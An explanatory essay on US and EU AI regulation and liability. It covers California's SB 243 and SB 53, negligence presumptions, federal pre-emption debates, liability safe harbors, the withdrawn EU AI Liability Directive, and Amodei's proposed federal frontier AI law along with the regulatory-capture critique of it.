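SB 243 grew partly out of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months after she sued, and she testified for it. Her case ended in a secret settlement with no public safety terms, but the law binds every companion chatbot operator in California. By helping to inspire the law, the suit may have protected more children than a verdict against one company could have.

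SB 53 grew out of companies' pledges. In their findings, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice" but that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Copying existing practice made the law easier for the developers to accept, but it also carried the frameworks' vagueness into the law.

European and Californian rules can also reinforce each other. The four dangers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework match the four that signatories of the EU code must assess. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention one of them, manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it because of the EU code. But SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, so California may now be able to enforce a commitment that OpenAI made to satisfy the EU.

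Laws can in turn make lawsuits easier to win. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four things are true:

1. The defendant broke a law.
2. The breach caused the injury.
3. The law aims to prevent that kind of injury.
4. The victim belongs to the group that the law protects.

Under SB 243, a family whose child died after using a companion chatbot with no suicide protocol could meet the first, third and fourth conditions fairly easily. The family would still have to prove that the missing protocol contributed to the death.

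SB 53 fits this rule less well because it is meant to prevent catastrophes, and its definition of a catastrophe does not cover a single death. A plaintiff could still show the jury that a company ignored its own framework, as evidence of carelessness. SB 53 also preserves people's rights under other laws, so a company that follows its framework can still lose a negligence case. If compliance were a complete defense, companies could limit their own liability through the frameworks they write.

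### Should federal law replace state AI laws?

President Trump has tried to curb state AI laws while Congress debates a national one. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a statute.

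Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company cannot train a different model for each state. If fifty states set different rules, the strictest state's rules could govern the whole country, although most Americans never voted for that state's legislators. This is a serious concern for rules about how a model behaves. It applies less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because New York copied California and a company can satisfy both incident deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

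The states' main objection is that Congress might override their laws without adequately replacing them. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a pre-emption clause in a defense bill. They argued that AI poses significant risks, especially to children, and that states need both their existing laws and new ones to respond (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)). Bonta, California's attorney general, used such powers in September 2026, when he served a subpoena on OpenAI while also monitoring the industry's compliance with the state's AI laws (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

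Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by the fall of 2026 (Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026)). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to block state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The next month, both representatives backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

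A strong federal law could therefore be better than the state laws it pre-empts. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires audits, and the Senate draft that Stan described in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, which neither state can do under these laws. But if Congress later weakened the federal law, or an agency failed to enforce it, no state could step in.

The wording of a federal law would also determine what happens to injury lawsuits. In Rose Cipollone's tobacco case, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" about cigarette warnings blocked some claims for damages as well as state statutes. If Congress pre-empted state AI "requirements" without an exception for injury claims, families could lose part of their cases against chatbot companies. The 1966 car safety law has such an exception, but it did not protect the lawsuits over missing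 airbags from pre-emption.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that the Democrats' midterm victory will not end the mixture of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Liability shields, safe harbors and the EU's abandoned directive

A liability shield protects a company from certain lawsuits, and a safe harbor does so only if the company meets set conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, for example, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, as long as the developers disclose technical details about the AI. Dean Ball's proposal for private governance would protect developers certified by a licensed private regulator from some injury claims.

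The argument for a safe harbor is that companies have a clear reason to take precautions now if they know which ones will protect them in a later lawsuit. Without one, juries decide years later what a company should have done, and some companies may withdraw useful products instead of taking that risk, as DuPont did with implant materials.

The argument against a full shield is that a certified company then has no reason to do more than the standard requires. The company usually understands its models better than the people who write the standard, and the standard may be out of date within months. A court could instead presume that a certified company was careful but let the plaintiff prove otherwise. This would give companies less certainty than a full shield but preserve some pressure to fix dangers that the standard missed. Meta's settlement with the states similarly presumes compliance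 for age checks by certified vendors.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits over AI easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

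Opponents of the directive could point to the EU's updated product liability law, which treats software as a product and must be applied by member states from December 9, 2026. That law makes companies pay for injuries from defective AI even if they were careful, so a second set of rules might have added more confusion than protection. But it covers only some kinds of harm, mainly injury, damaged property and lost data. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system would have gained more from the abandoned directive, because the company holds the evidence. Members of the European Parliament are now divided over whether to revive the directive, partly for these reasons.

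### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government stop dangerous training. Amodei does not want a general pause, but developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

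Under the plan, a law would bind Anthropic's rivals too, which addresses the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. A law would also avoid much of the antitrust risk that competitors would face if they privately agreed to slow down.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor, and they would help regulators decide what counts as a good test. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would exempt most start-ups, but it would not help a challenger that has just grown large enough to threaten the leaders.

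The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. The waiting period would hurt the company with the strongest model most, so it would be a poor way for a leader to protect its position. Testing standards would be easier to skew in Anthropic's favor, because its staff know the methods best. Congress could reduce that risk by having independent scientists write the tests and publishing the companies' comments on them.
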